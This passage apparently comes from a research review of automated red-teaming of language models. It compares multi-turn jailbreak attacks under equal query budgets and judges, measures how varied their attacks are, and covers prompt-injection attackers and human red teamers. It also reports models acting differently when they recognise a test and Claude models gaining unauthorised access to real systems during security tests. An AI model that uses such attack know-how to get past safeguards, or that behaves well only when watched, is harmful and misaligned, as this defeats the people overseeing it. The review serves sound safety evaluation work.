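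A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. To make Petri's scenarios more believable, Anthropic revised the seeds and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting. Together, these changes made Claude models show awareness of being tested less often, with a median drop of 47%. But a lower score can also mean that a model missed the opportunity for misconduct. Several targets took fewer unrequested actions after the changes, apparently because the revised scenarios placed that opportunity later and among routine material, where some targets didn't notice it.

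The problem has grown since. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (November 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2: in 43% of the audit transcripts, an analysis of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. cheema objects that the report hardly estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. An experiment on the older Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, gives some indication. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test awareness, the model cooperated modestly more with misuse and harmful system prompts. For that model, the ordinary audit probably made these failures look somewhat rarer than they would be in use.

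More realistic tests can also restrict the search. Dish, an add-on for Petri, runs the target inside the software that would surround it in real use. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains that this software supplies the system prompt and tools, so the auditor no longer writes them. The test therefore can't show what the model would do with a different system prompt or different tools.

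Petri keeps the other assumption, that a failure fits in one conversation. It runs many seeds in parallel, but the judge scores each transcript separately, so the two chats about the detective novel would both pass.

Simulated tools also can't reproduce failures that depend on real consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in a set that this scan had missed. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Its first stage selected transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public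 network addresses, so it would have missed most failures of other kinds.

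## Which method finds more when budget and judge are held equal?

Most attacks come with their own budget and judge. When one has a higher success rate than another, it may search better, or it may have had more attempts or a more lenient judge. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates can be compared only if both estimate the same quantity and each measures it accurately.

Zhang and colleagues built MT-JailBench, published in May 2026, to compare attacks under the same budget and judge. They rebuilt five attacks (Crescendo, Chain of Attack, FITD, X-Teaming and ActorAttack, which they call ActorBreaker) and ran them on the 159 standard HarmBench goals. Qwen-2.5-32B wrote the messages for all five, so no attack benefited from a stronger model. The four main targets were GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Llama-3 models, so the success rates are weak evidence about current systems.

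MT-JailBench divides every attack into five parts that a tester can swap separately. The strategy sets the general direction of the conversation, and prompt generation turns it into messages. Evaluation is the judge, refinement rewrites messages that did badly, and flow control determines whether to continue, retry, restart or stop. In the detective case, the strategy might be to discuss alibis. If the model refused a question about the gardener, refinement would soften the wording, and flow control would determine whether to send the softer version or start a new conversation.

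ActorAttack and X-Teaming generate several strategies per goal, while the other three attacks keep one. Crescendo and X-Teaming write their messages during the conversation. The rest write them beforehand and repair them when the target refuses.

### The effect of the budget

Under the full budget, each attack ran much as its developers had configured it and could use up to 50 queries per goal. X-Teaming could try ten strategies and ActorAttack five actors. Under the limited budget, every attack had ten queries, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Conversations had up to five turns under both budgets.

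With a smaller budget, ActorAttack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 64.8% to 30.8%. Across the four targets, ActorAttack lost between 20 and 36 points, X-Teaming between 16 and 31, and Chain of Attack between 12 and 35. FITD lost at most 7.5 points. Crescendo rose from 74.2% to 79.3% on GPT-4o and changed by at most about three points on the other targets. The smaller budget is unlikely to have improved Crescendo, so the five-point rise gives an idea of how much these results vary by chance.

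The limited budget also restricted how the attacks could search. With one actor and no restarts, ActorAttack can only follow and repair a single plan. Crescendo doesn't restart even with the full budget, so the limit restricted it less.

A later experiment in the same paper gave X-Teaming one strategy and 20 queries, which helps separate the effect of fewer strategies from that of fewer queries. On GPT-5 and both Llama models, X-Teaming lost 16 to 29 points when it went from ten strategies and 50 queries to one strategy and 20 queries. Cutting the queries from 20 to 10 lowered its results by only another 1 to 5 points. On those targets, X-Teaming seems to have depended mainly on being able to start over with another strategy. On GPT-4o, it lost about 6 points in the first step and 10 in the second.

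### The effect of the judge

Zhang and colleagues then rechecked the full-budget results, counting a success only if three judges agreed. Two of the judges came from Chain of Attack and FITD, and the third used a five-point scale adapted from ActorAttack and X-Teaming. On GPT-4o, FITD's success rate fell from 86.8% to 17.6%. Chain of Attack's rate, which had been the highest under the attacks' own judges, fell from 92.5% to 49.1%.

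FITD's measured success rate fell by more than half when the judge from Chain of Attack replaced FITD's own. The researchers suggest that a judge designed for one attack may overfit to it and inflate that attack's score.

The three-judge rule also has weaknesses. All three judges are GPT-4o with different instructions, so they may share errors. The rule may also understate what FITD can do. An attack normally stops when its own judge reports success, so a lenient judge can end a conversation at a vague answer when another turn might have produced an explicit one. The 17.6% therefore measures FITD together with its judge, and the same messages might score higher with a stricter judge.

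Other studies have found that the choice of judge has equally large effects. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small models. Translating requests into less common languages ranked first when the judge looked only for refusal phrases (96.0%) and last when a language model rated the content (2.7%). On one of the models, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back into English. In *SEMA*'s tests on GPT-oss-20B, ActorAttack succeeded on 91.7% of HarmBench goals when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but on 14.1% and 3.2% according to two judges that assessed the content.

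The table shows how the two controls changed the success rates on GPT-4o, in percent.

| Attack | Full budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Full budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 80.5 | 49.1 | 44.7 |
| ActorAttack | 64.8 | 30.8 | 43.4 | 19.5 |
| FITD | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
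| X-Teaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 72.6 | 59.8 |

The measured benefit of a larger budget also depends on the judge. On GPT-5, the larger budget raised Chain of Attack's success rate by 35 points according to its own judge, but by less than 10 points when three judges had to agree. At least one other judge therefore rejected most of the apparent successes that the extra queries added.

### Both controls together

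With the limited budget and three judges, Crescendo had the highest success rate on three of the four targets and X-Teaming on GPT-5.

| Target | Crescendo | X-Teaming | Chain of Attack | ActorAttack | FITD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 59.8% | 44.7% | 19.5% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 25.2% | 11.3% | 10.7% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.5% | 59.1% | 40.3% | 17.6% | 28.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.9% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 18.9% | 22.6% |

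The gaps between Crescendo and X-Teaming are 7 to 12 goals out of 159, so chance could explain any one of them. Both did much better than ActorAttack and FITD on every target except GPT-5, where all success rates were low.

These results count against the idea that an attack will find more failures if it can vary more. X-Teaming can change its whole plan as well as its next message, but it did no better overall than an attack with one fixed strategy. However, X-Teaming couldn't use its other plans under the limited budget, so the comparison left out much of the variation it normally has.

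With the full budget of 50 queries per goal and three judges, X-Teaming led Crescendo on all four targets, by 7 to 19 points. That comparison favours X-Teaming, because Crescendo couldn't restart and so couldn't use most of its queries. A tester with ten queries per goal should probably choose Crescendo for most of these models. For a tester with 50, the results don't show whether using X-Teaming's list of strategies is better than running Crescendo several times.

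Rankings of single-message attacks also depend on the budget. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 such attacks using the same number of queries to the target. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP, which searches a tree of prompts, led after five queries with a success rate of 60.5%, against 43.5% for Best-of-N, which sends many randomly altered versions of the request. After 100 queries, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%.

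Averaged over five targets, Best-of-N had a success rate of 81.3% and TAP 70.3%. CodeAttack, which uses eight fixed templates to present the request as code, reached 90.7% with at most eight queries. For single messages, simple searches often found as much as sophisticated ones, or more. But one automated judge scored all these results, so some of the successes that took many attempts may be false positives.

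Attacks that send the target the same number of queries can also differ in how much compute they use. ReNeLLM, the most successful attack in *Fair ASR*, needed only 3.9 queries per goal on average, but it called its attacker model repeatedly to rewrite each prompt before sending it. X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack, uses three language-model steps for each rewrite during refinement, and a limit on target queries doesn't include those steps.

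### Which part of an attack matters most?

To find out what made some attacks better, Zhang and colleagues started with Crescendo and replaced one part at a time with the corresponding part from another attack. They compared prompt generators first, then refinement methods, then flow control, keeping the best version after each stage. The target was GPT-4o, with 20 queries per goal.

Prompt generation affected the success rate most. Crescendo's generator worked best, and replacing it with any other lowered the success rate substantially. Refinement and flow control had moderate effects. The researchers note that the two most successful attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, both generate each message using the target's earlier replies, which may explain their success.

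The swaps don't establish that, because the generators differ in other ways too. The researchers also simplified the parts to make them fit together. ActorAttack's generator had one actor and X-Teaming's had one strategy, so neither could draw on its usual variety. Five versions of each of the three parts make 125 possible combinations, and the procedure tries at most 13. It would miss a generator that works well only with its own method of refinement.

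### Named strategies or repeated attempts?

Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) earlier tested how many plans the attack needs in *X-Teaming*. Against a version of Llama-3-8B with extra training to resist multi-turn attacks, the attack succeeded on 70.7% of goals with ten plans per goal and 97.6% with 40. They concluded that the attack needs sufficiently varied strategies. But each new plan is also another attempt, as with ActorAttack's extra actors, so the extra attempts alone might explain the gain.

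Zhang and colleagues compared the two sources of variety more directly. They ran Crescendo's generator up to 15 times on each goal with the same strategy, relying on random sampling to vary the conversations. They also ran X-Teaming's generator up to 15 times on each goal, using a different strategy from a prepared list each time. Both generators used X-Teaming's refinement and flow control, and the researchers stopped attacking a goal once an attack on it had succeeded.

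Crescendo's generator reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while X-Teaming's improved more slowly and ended at about the same level. Attacks on some goals failed in all 15 runs. A tester can therefore get more out of a larger budget without a list of named strategies, and may do as well by running one good strategy repeatedly.

X-Teaming's list of strategies may still have helped its weaker generator catch up with Crescendo's, which was already better in a single run. Running X-Teaming's generator 15 times with only one of its strategies would have shown how much the list contributed.

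### Recombining the best parts

CrescendoX, the best combination from the swaps, uses Crescendo's prompt generation and X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. When each attack had 20 queries per goal, CrescendoX scored higher than both source attacks on 19 of 21 targets. Its median lead over the better source attack on those 19 was about 14 points. On Qwen 3.5 Flash, CrescendoX succeeded on 65.4% of goals, Crescendo on 28.3% and X-Teaming on 23.3%. On Gemini 3 Pro, CrescendoX succeeded on one more goal than Crescendo.

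The researchers chose the parts by testing only on GPT-4o, so the gains on other models are good evidence that the parts work well together more generally. Only the five-point judge scored these runs. Three added defences made little difference to CrescendoX, which still succeeded on 79% to 86% of goals against defended versions of Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o.

CrescendoX has no more strategies than Crescendo, but it uses more of what it observes. Crescendo's flow control retries only after the lowest possible score and otherwise moves on, whereas X-Teaming's moves on only when a reply beats the best score so far. A richer representation helped here by improving how the attack used feedback, not by adding plans.

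The two exceptions to CrescendoX's better overall record were Claude Sonnet 4.5, where plain Crescendo succeeded on 30.8% of goals and CrescendoX on 24.5%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, where the rates were 21.4% and 18.2%. X-Teaming succeeded on 3.1% and 0.6%. Its rule may waste queries on a model that refuses often, because the attack keeps retrying a turn that a less demanding rule would have accepted.

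### Six scores for one attack

X-Teaming's published success rates on GPT-4o range from 48% to 94.3%. Rahman and colleagues reported the highest figure when they introduced the attack, and Guo and colleagues reported the lowest when they compared it with DialTree. Zhang and colleagues reported the four in between.

| Test | Success rate | Strategies per goal | Turns | Query limit | What counts as success |
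|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 94.3% | 10 | 7 | Four rewrites per turn | Top score from GPT-4o |
| MT-JailBench, full budget | 87.9% | 10 | 5 | 50 | Five-point judge |
| MT-JailBench, CrescendoX comparison | 81.8% | 1 | 5 | 20 | Five-point judge |
| MT-JailBench, limited budget | 71.7% | 1 | 5 | 10 | Five-point judge |
| MT-JailBench, limited budget | 59.8% | 1 | 5 | 10 | Three judges agree |
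| DialTree comparison | 48.0% | One attempt | 5 | One attempt | Top score from GPT-4o |

The number of attempts per goal explains much of the range in success rates. Guo and colleagues point out that the original figure was based on ten attempts per goal, while theirs was based on one. When they gave X-Teaming more attempts, its average success rate over four targets rose from 44.9% with one to 69.6% with three and 78.9% with five. DialTree's rose from 85.1% with one attempt to 99.5% with five, so its lead shrank from 40 percentage points to 21.

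X-Teaming scored 71.7% with one strategy and ten queries in MT-JailBench but 48.0% in the DialTree comparison. The number of attempts can't explain the gap, and both tests used GPT-4o as a judge on a five-point scale. But the DialTree comparison cut the target's replies off at 150 tokens, roughly a hundred words, which leaves little room for an answer detailed enough to earn the top score. It also used all 200 standard HarmBench goals, while MT-JailBench used 159. Neither paper tested how much these choices affect the score.

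Results differ even among papers that all allow one attempt. On Llama-3.1-8B, X-Teaming scored 43.0% in the DialTree comparison, 38.4% in He and colleagues' tests of TRACE, and 22.0% in *SEMA*. *SEMA*'s figure is probably low because X-Teaming had adapted its messages to GPT-4o's replies, not Llama's, and only the last reply counted.

These differences make it risky to take a rival attack's score from another paper or to run that attack under different conditions. The X-Teaming paper reports scores on GPT-4o of 94.3% for X-Teaming and 46.0% for Crescendo, a gap of 48 points. When MT-JailBench tested both with the same budget and judges, Crescendo led by 7.5 points. Ulurmak and Kurban, who reviewed 373 studies, avoided comparing numbers across papers when the protocols measured different things.

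### Trained attackers, dialogue trees and other goals

None of the five attacks in MT-JailBench trains its attacker or searches a tree of dialogues. The closest comparison that includes both kinds of attack is by He and colleagues, who gave each attack one attempt of up to five turns and used the same judge throughout. Averaged over three small open models, the three prompted attacks (Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming) succeeded on 32% to 40% of the same 159 HarmBench goals, the tree search MUSE-A on 26%, and three trained attackers on 68% to 83%.

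Training comes out far ahead in those figures, but the full budgets weren't equal. TRACE, the highest scorer, was trained against each model it was tested on, and the queries used in training don't count towards its single attempt. Those extra queries may hardly matter to a developer who will test the same model thousands of times, but they could determine which method an outside tester with a small query quota chooses.

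A trained attacker's lead can also depend on the judge. On HarmBench, with GPT-oss-20B as the target, one judge scored *SEMA* at 39.0% and Crescendo at 35.2%, while a second judge scored both at 15.1%. On AdvBench, the source of SEMA's training goals, SEMA led by about 15 points or more with either judge.

The choice of goals can also reverse a ranking, and MT-JailBench uses only one set. In the TRACE comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, X-Teaming beat ActorAttack by about 9 points on HarmBench but trailed it by 5.5 and 7.5 points on two other collections.

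Using the same budget and judge makes success rates comparable, but it doesn't show whether two attacks find different failures. Under these conditions, Crescendo succeeded on 107 of the 159 goals against GPT-4o, and X-Teaming succeeded on 95. Together they could have succeeded on as few as 107 goals, if Crescendo achieved every goal that X-Teaming did, or on all 159, if their successes overlapped as little as possible.

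## How varied are the failures that each method finds?

An attacker can succeed on nearly every goal with almost the same attack each time. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ADV-LLM, a trained attacker that writes single messages, with ten attempts at each AdvBench goal. It succeeded on 93.8% of goals against Llama-3.1-8B, but its prompts hardly differed except in the goal they named. They scored 0.0042 for variety on a scale from 0 to 1, while the multi-turn attacks in the same test scored between 0.17 and 0.36. ADV-LLM had found roughly one weakness in Llama and exploited it on nearly 500 goals. The same prompts succeeded on only 1.9% of goals against Claude Opus 4.6.

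### Measuring variety

ASR doesn't measure how varied the failures are, because it counts only the goals an attacker achieves. Suppose two attackers each try to make the bookshop's assistant reveal the endings of ten novels, and each succeeds on eight. Both have an ASR of 80%, even if one found a single way to make the assistant fail and the other found several.

| How the attacker got the ending | Attacker A | Attacker B |
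|---|---|---|
| Claimed to be the book's translator | 8 | 3 |
| Asked about one chapter at a time | 0 | 2 |
| Asked for a quiz with answers | 0 | 2 |
| Asked in French | 0 | 1 |
| **ASR** | **80%** | **80%** |
| **Distinct successful strategies** | **1** | **4** |

If the bookshop then trains the assistant to distrust people who claim to be translators, A's success rate falls to zero, while B's old attacks still work on half the novels. A tester who used only A would think the problem was solved. The two methods Zhang and colleagues compared could differ in the same way, even though repeating one strategy reached about the same success rate as using a list of named ones.

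The simplest way to measure variety is by shared wording. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many short runs of words a text shares with other texts. Self-BLEU compares each attack in a set with all the others and averages the results, so a higher score means less variety. Guo and colleagues used it to compare DialTree's practice conversations. But Self-BLEU misses attacks that repeat the same request in different words, such as "Who could unlock the garden gate?" and "Which of them had a key to it?", which have no words in common.

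Embeddings come closer to measuring meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. For $n$ attacks with embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_n$, the variety score in *CoFiBreak* is the average distance between pairs:

$$\mathrm{Div}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{1-\cos(e_i,e_j)}{2}$$

Two embeddings that point in the same direction have a cosine of 1, so a set of identical attacks scores 0. For conversations, the researchers calculate the score separately at each turn and average the results.

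This measure has a serious flaw when the attacks have different goals. *CoFiBreak* demonstrates this by comparing the embeddings of prompts that a language model wrote for 50 AdvBench goals using five named strategies.

| What two prompts have in common | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Goal and strategy | 0.717 |
| Goal only | 0.649 |
| Strategy only | 0.347 |

Changing the strategy lowered the similarity by 0.068, and changing the goal lowered it by 0.370, more than five times as much. In three further tests, with another embedding model or another list of strategies, changing the goal had 2.3 to 3.2 times the effect of changing the strategy. An attacker that puts many goals into one template can therefore look varied. ADV-LLM scored 0.305 on AdvBench before the researchers removed from the embeddings whatever a simple linear model could use to identify the goal, and 0.0042 afterward.

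The embedding-distance score also includes failed attacks. TROJail had the second-highest score on AdvBench, 0.340, but succeeded on 11.0% of goals against Claude Opus 4.6. Most of its variety was therefore in attacks that did not work on that model.

A third approach is to label the strategies in each successful attack and count the distinct ones. The count grows with the number of successes, so a fair comparison uses the same number of successes from each attacker. In the example above, attacker B's eight successes contain four distinct strategies, but two of them chosen at random contain only 1.8 on average. Ecologists make the same correction, called rarefaction, when they compare the number of species at two sites.

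The count also depends on how finely the list divides strategies. With a list of 397 strategies, CoFiBreak conversations contained 3.07 on average and TROJail conversations 2.91. When the researchers grouped the list into seven broad types, TROJail was slightly ahead, with an average of 1.90 types to CoFiBreak's 1.87.

None of these measures shows which kinds of harm an attacker can produce. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) address this in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* by reporting a separate success rate for each kind of goal. They warn that an attacker trained with a general safety classifier as its judge may learn to elicit only profanity, even if the classifier can detect many other harms.

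### How training narrows an attacker

Rewarding an attacker only for success does not encourage it to try anything new once it has an attack that works. Bullwinkel and colleagues had seen their attacker converge on a few framings, and Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tried to reproduce this with single-message attacks. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model attacked the small model Phi-4-mini, which was meanwhile trained to refuse the attacks that had worked. Each of the 12 rounds updated the attacker twice and the defender once.

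Tava tracks variety with Attack Diversity Retention (ADR), computed from eight attacks that the attacker wrote for each of 26 AdvBench goals. ADR is the average embedding distance between attacks with the same goal, divided by the same average for the untrained attacker. An ADR of 0.75 means that the average distance is a quarter smaller than the untrained attacker's. ADR compares only attacks with the same goal, so differences between goals can't inflate it. The success rates in the table are for attacks on the original, untrained defender.

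| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after round 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| ADR after round 8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| ADR after round 12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| ADR after round 12, comparing attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| ASR@1, untrained attacker | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| ASR@1 after round 12 | 85% | 58% | 77% |
| Hypothetical or fictional framing, share of successes at the last update | 79% | 63% | 32% |

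All three attackers lost more than a third of their variety while becoming much more successful. Part of the loss occurred because their attacks got longer, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Among attacks of similar length, variety still fell by 28% to 32%.

Variety rose before it declined. In run 1, it reached 1.41 times its starting level after one update, and in run 2 it reached 1.66 times after two. A tester who measured variety only after these first updates would have concluded that training made the attacker more varied.

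Runs 1 and 3 ended with the same ADR but very different attacks. In run 1, nearly four-fifths of the successes used hypothetical or fictional framing. In run 3, 32% used that framing, 30% used invented backstories, 19% used changes of format and 17% used attempts to override earlier instructions. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so the strategies a tester gets from training one attacker depend on chance. Training several attackers and pooling their attacks would probably cover more strategies. ASR@8 reached 100% in every run, so it does not show these differences.

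Tava ended the runs after interim checks had shown the ADR below 0.75, which makes the result look somewhat more certain than it is. The experiment also didn't include an attacker trained against a fixed defender, so it doesn't show how much of the narrowing came from training the two models together.

### Rewarding new attacks

For several years, researchers have tried to prevent this narrowing. Tava describes how curiosity-driven red teaming (2024) gives the attacker an extra reward for novelty, and how Rainbow Teaming (2024) uses quality-diversity search, which looks for many different kinds of good solutions instead of the single best one.

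The best-known quality-diversity algorithm is MAP-Elites, from 2015. It divides candidates into cells by chosen characteristics and keeps the best candidate in each cell. In the detective novel example, each cell might combine a pretext with a number of turns. An ordinary search that kept its four highest-scoring conversations could end up with four that use the translator pretext. MAP-Elites would also keep the best quiz and the best chapter-by-chapter conversation, even if both scored lower than those four.

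The designer still has to choose the characteristics that define the cells. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used MAP-Elites with cells based on an attack's length and how different it was from other attacks. On such a grid, the same pretext written at several lengths can occupy several cells.

According to *CoFiBreak*, early curiosity methods let the attacker choose what to attack, so it could earn a novelty reward by changing the subject instead of finding another way to reach the same goal. These methods also can't run directly on AdvBench or HarmBench, which set the goals in advance.

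CoFiBreak, from October 2026, keeps the goal fixed. It uses SEMA's reward for success and adds two rewards for variety. For the coarse one, a judge model labels every turn with any of seven broad strategies, such as gradual escalation or role-play, which come from Song and colleagues' earlier work on MultiBreak. Let $p_{i,k}$ be strategy $k$'s share of the labels in conversation $i$, and $\bar p_k$ its average share in the group of practice conversations for that goal. The reward is

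$$R_i^{\text{strat}}=-\sum_k p_{i,k}\ln \bar p_k+0.3\sum_k p_{i,k}\ln p_{i,k}.$$

The first part is larger when the conversation uses strategies that are rare in its group. The second is a small penalty for mixing many strategies. If three of four conversations use only escalation and the fourth uses only role-play, the average shares are 0.75 for escalation and 0.25 for role-play. Each escalation conversation then gets 0.29, and the role-play conversation gets 1.39.

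An attacker could satisfy this reward with seven templates, one per strategy. The fine reward discourages that by comparing embeddings after removing the goal. It is higher when a conversation is far from both its nearest neighbour in the group and the most similar conversations from earlier in training.

Only conversations that score above 0.45 for success can earn either reward. Removing this condition in a test on 30 goals raised variety from 0.26 to 0.32 but lowered first-attempt success from 66.7% to 41.3%. But under the condition, a new kind of attack that nearly works gets no reward for being new, so the rewards do little to encourage its development.

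### More strategies from the same representation

CoFiBreak and SEMA search in nearly the same way. Both start from Llama-3.1-8B, train against the same model and write every message before the target replies. On AdvBench with ten attempts, their success rates against Llama were almost equal (98.8% for CoFiBreak and 97.1% for SEMA), but CoFiBreak's attacks were about twice as varied (0.363 versus 0.174).

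The researchers counted strategies by labelling successful conversations from the 397-item HarmBench list, which they had not used in training. For the same number of successes, CoFiBreak used 1.9 times as many distinct strategies as SEMA on GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times as many on Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times as many on Gemini 3.1 Pro. SEMA's representation could therefore probably express many strategies that its reward did not encourage.

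SEMA was the strongest of the five rival attackers in this count, but the count did not include Crescendo, which had the second-highest HarmBench success rate on Claude Opus 4.6. The labels also record which strategies appeared in a successful conversation, but not which ones caused the success.

Greater variety helped much more against some targets than others. On AdvBench, CoFiBreak's ASR@10 against Claude Opus 4.6 was 71.0%, compared with 36.0% for Crescendo and 24.4% for SEMA. Against GPT-5-mini, however, SEMA reached 26.9% and CoFiBreak 20.0%.

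The targets also failed in different ways. GPT-5-mini was most vulnerable to requests hidden in a fictional setting, and Claude Opus 4.6 to requests for instructions one step at a time. Gemini 3.1 Pro shared many of Claude's weaknesses but complied more often with openly illicit requests. All three received the same attacks, so these differences come from the targets. The ten most common strategies made up only about half of the uses on each model. A tester whose attacker relied on fiction would find many of GPT-5-mini's failures but could easily underestimate the risk from Claude.

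A more successful attacker is not necessarily more varied. When two sizes of Qwen replaced the Llama attacker, with the same rewards, the larger one had a higher first-attempt success rate than the smaller one (78.0% versus 44.0%) but lower variety (0.193 versus 0.224).

CoFiBreak's list of strategies is fixed. If the attacker invented an eighth broad strategy, the coarse reward would ignore it or misclassify it as one of the seven. The fine reward might still encourage it, but it could also be missing from the count of 397.

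### When rewording passes for novelty

An attacker can also earn a reward for variety without finding anything new. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in attackers that, like GPT-Red, write prompt injections against AI agents. They train in much the same way as attackers that converse with the target, but their attacks are not conversations.

RL-Hammer, one of the two attackers examined, has optional variety rewards based on BLEU or embedding distance. Its developers found that the attacker could earn these rewards by changing capitalization and wording, or by putting irrelevant text in front of the same attack. The other attacker, PISmith, gets a bonus for less predictable word choices, but the bonus shrinks once its attacks start to work.

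To study strategies rather than wording, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent. An algorithm condensed these descriptions into a small dictionary of strategies. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the dictionary explained attacks from an unrelated method, ChatInject. If an attacker kept finding new strategies that other methods also use, this score should have risen during training. The score for RL-Hammer levelled off near 0.20 on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B, while the score for PISmith stalled or fell.

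PIPETTE's own attacker earns an extra reward when an attack succeeds and the current dictionary explains it poorly. The program rebuilds the dictionary during training, so a new strategy soon stops earning the extra reward. This attacker reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama, but the test used only one unfamiliar method, and nobody had checked the model that assigned the scores against human judgement.

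An attacker's score on a measure it was trained to improve is weak evidence of variety. CoFiBreak's count of 397 strategies is more convincing than its embedding score because its training did not reward the count.

### What people find that programs miss

Attacks written by people are another way to check what automated attacks miss. The 537 conversations in MHJ, which *M2S* later converted into single prompts, come from experienced red teamers. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had them attack four defended versions of a small Llama 3 model in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. Each red teamer had up to 30 minutes per goal, and up to three could try the same goal.

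The researchers also ran six automated single-turn attacks and counted a goal as achieved if any of the six worked. On the three defences with open code, people's success rate across the 240 HarmBench goals was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the six attacks' combined rate. People also achieved 70.4% of the goals against a fourth defence, CYGNET, whose developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks in their tests.

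People found different failures from the automated attacks, not only more of them. CYGNET had resisted automated attacks better than another defence, RR, but people broke CYGNET more often than RR. A developer who chose between the two using the automated scores would therefore have picked the one that was weaker against people. Some kinds of harm, such as harassment, were also harder for automated attacks to elicit than for people.

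The comparison doesn't show that people are generally better attackers than programs, because the red teamers could hold a conversation and choose among three temperature settings, while every automated attack had to work in one message. About 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn. Li, Han and colleagues left out Crescendo because its code was not yet available, and they warn against treating the results as a direct contest. On other models, the single-prompt versions in *M2S* worked about as well on average as the original conversations, so the people's ideas and wording probably contributed to the gap too.

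A defence can also work better against human attacks than automated ones. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that reads internal signals in Llama-3.1-8B as the model processes a user's messages. Given a random MHJ attack and a random ordinary conversation, the detector rated the attack as more suspicious 76% of the time. For successful Crescendo attacks, it did so 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The two sets of attacks had different goals and targets, which may explain part of the difference, but a developer who tested this detector only on human attacks would have missed its weakness against Crescendo.

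A newer comparison suggests that much of people's advantage over automated search comes from having many people try each scenario. Nasr and colleagues ran a prompt-injection contest with over 500 participants and compared the results with their MAP-Elites search on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario. But of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The search ran only once per scenario, whereas many people attempted each one independently. Nasr and colleagues expect the search to do much better with several separate runs.

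### Do varied attacks make better defences?

Developers often train models on the attacks that red teaming finds. If those attacks repeat one strategy, the model may learn to resist only that strategy. *PIPETTE* tests this for prompt injection. It trains two small models on the attacks that each attacker collected, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy examples of good behaviour. It then tries three unfamiliar attacks on each trained model in 40 tasks. The table shows the highest of the three success rates, so lower is better for the defender.

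| Defender and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Training on a more successful attacker's attacks did not reliably produce a better defence. While collecting attacks on Qwen, PISmith succeeded on 68.8% of the practice tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.4%. Yet training on PISmith's attacks gave a weaker defence than training on RL-Hammer's in three of the four cases. PIPETTE's more varied attacks gave the strongest defence in all four.

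In three of the four cases, the model trained on PIPETTE's attacks also completed more ordinary tasks than the other two models, so its resistance to attacks doesn't seem to come from refusing to do anything.

With 40 tasks, PIPETTE leads the better of its rivals by three to six tasks per row, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Its attacker also collected 16% to 18% more attacks than PISmith, but quantity alone is unlikely to explain the lead, since PISmith collected 67% more than RL-Hammer on Qwen and produced a much worse defence under reinforcement learning. Even so, He and colleagues do not claim that strategy coverage is the only cause.

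The evidence for conversations is weaker. *CoFiBreak* proposes using its attacks to train safeguards but does not train any. Tava's defender learned from an attacker whose attacks became less varied, but the experiment didn't test it against unfamiliar attacks, and it trained only on single-message attacks.
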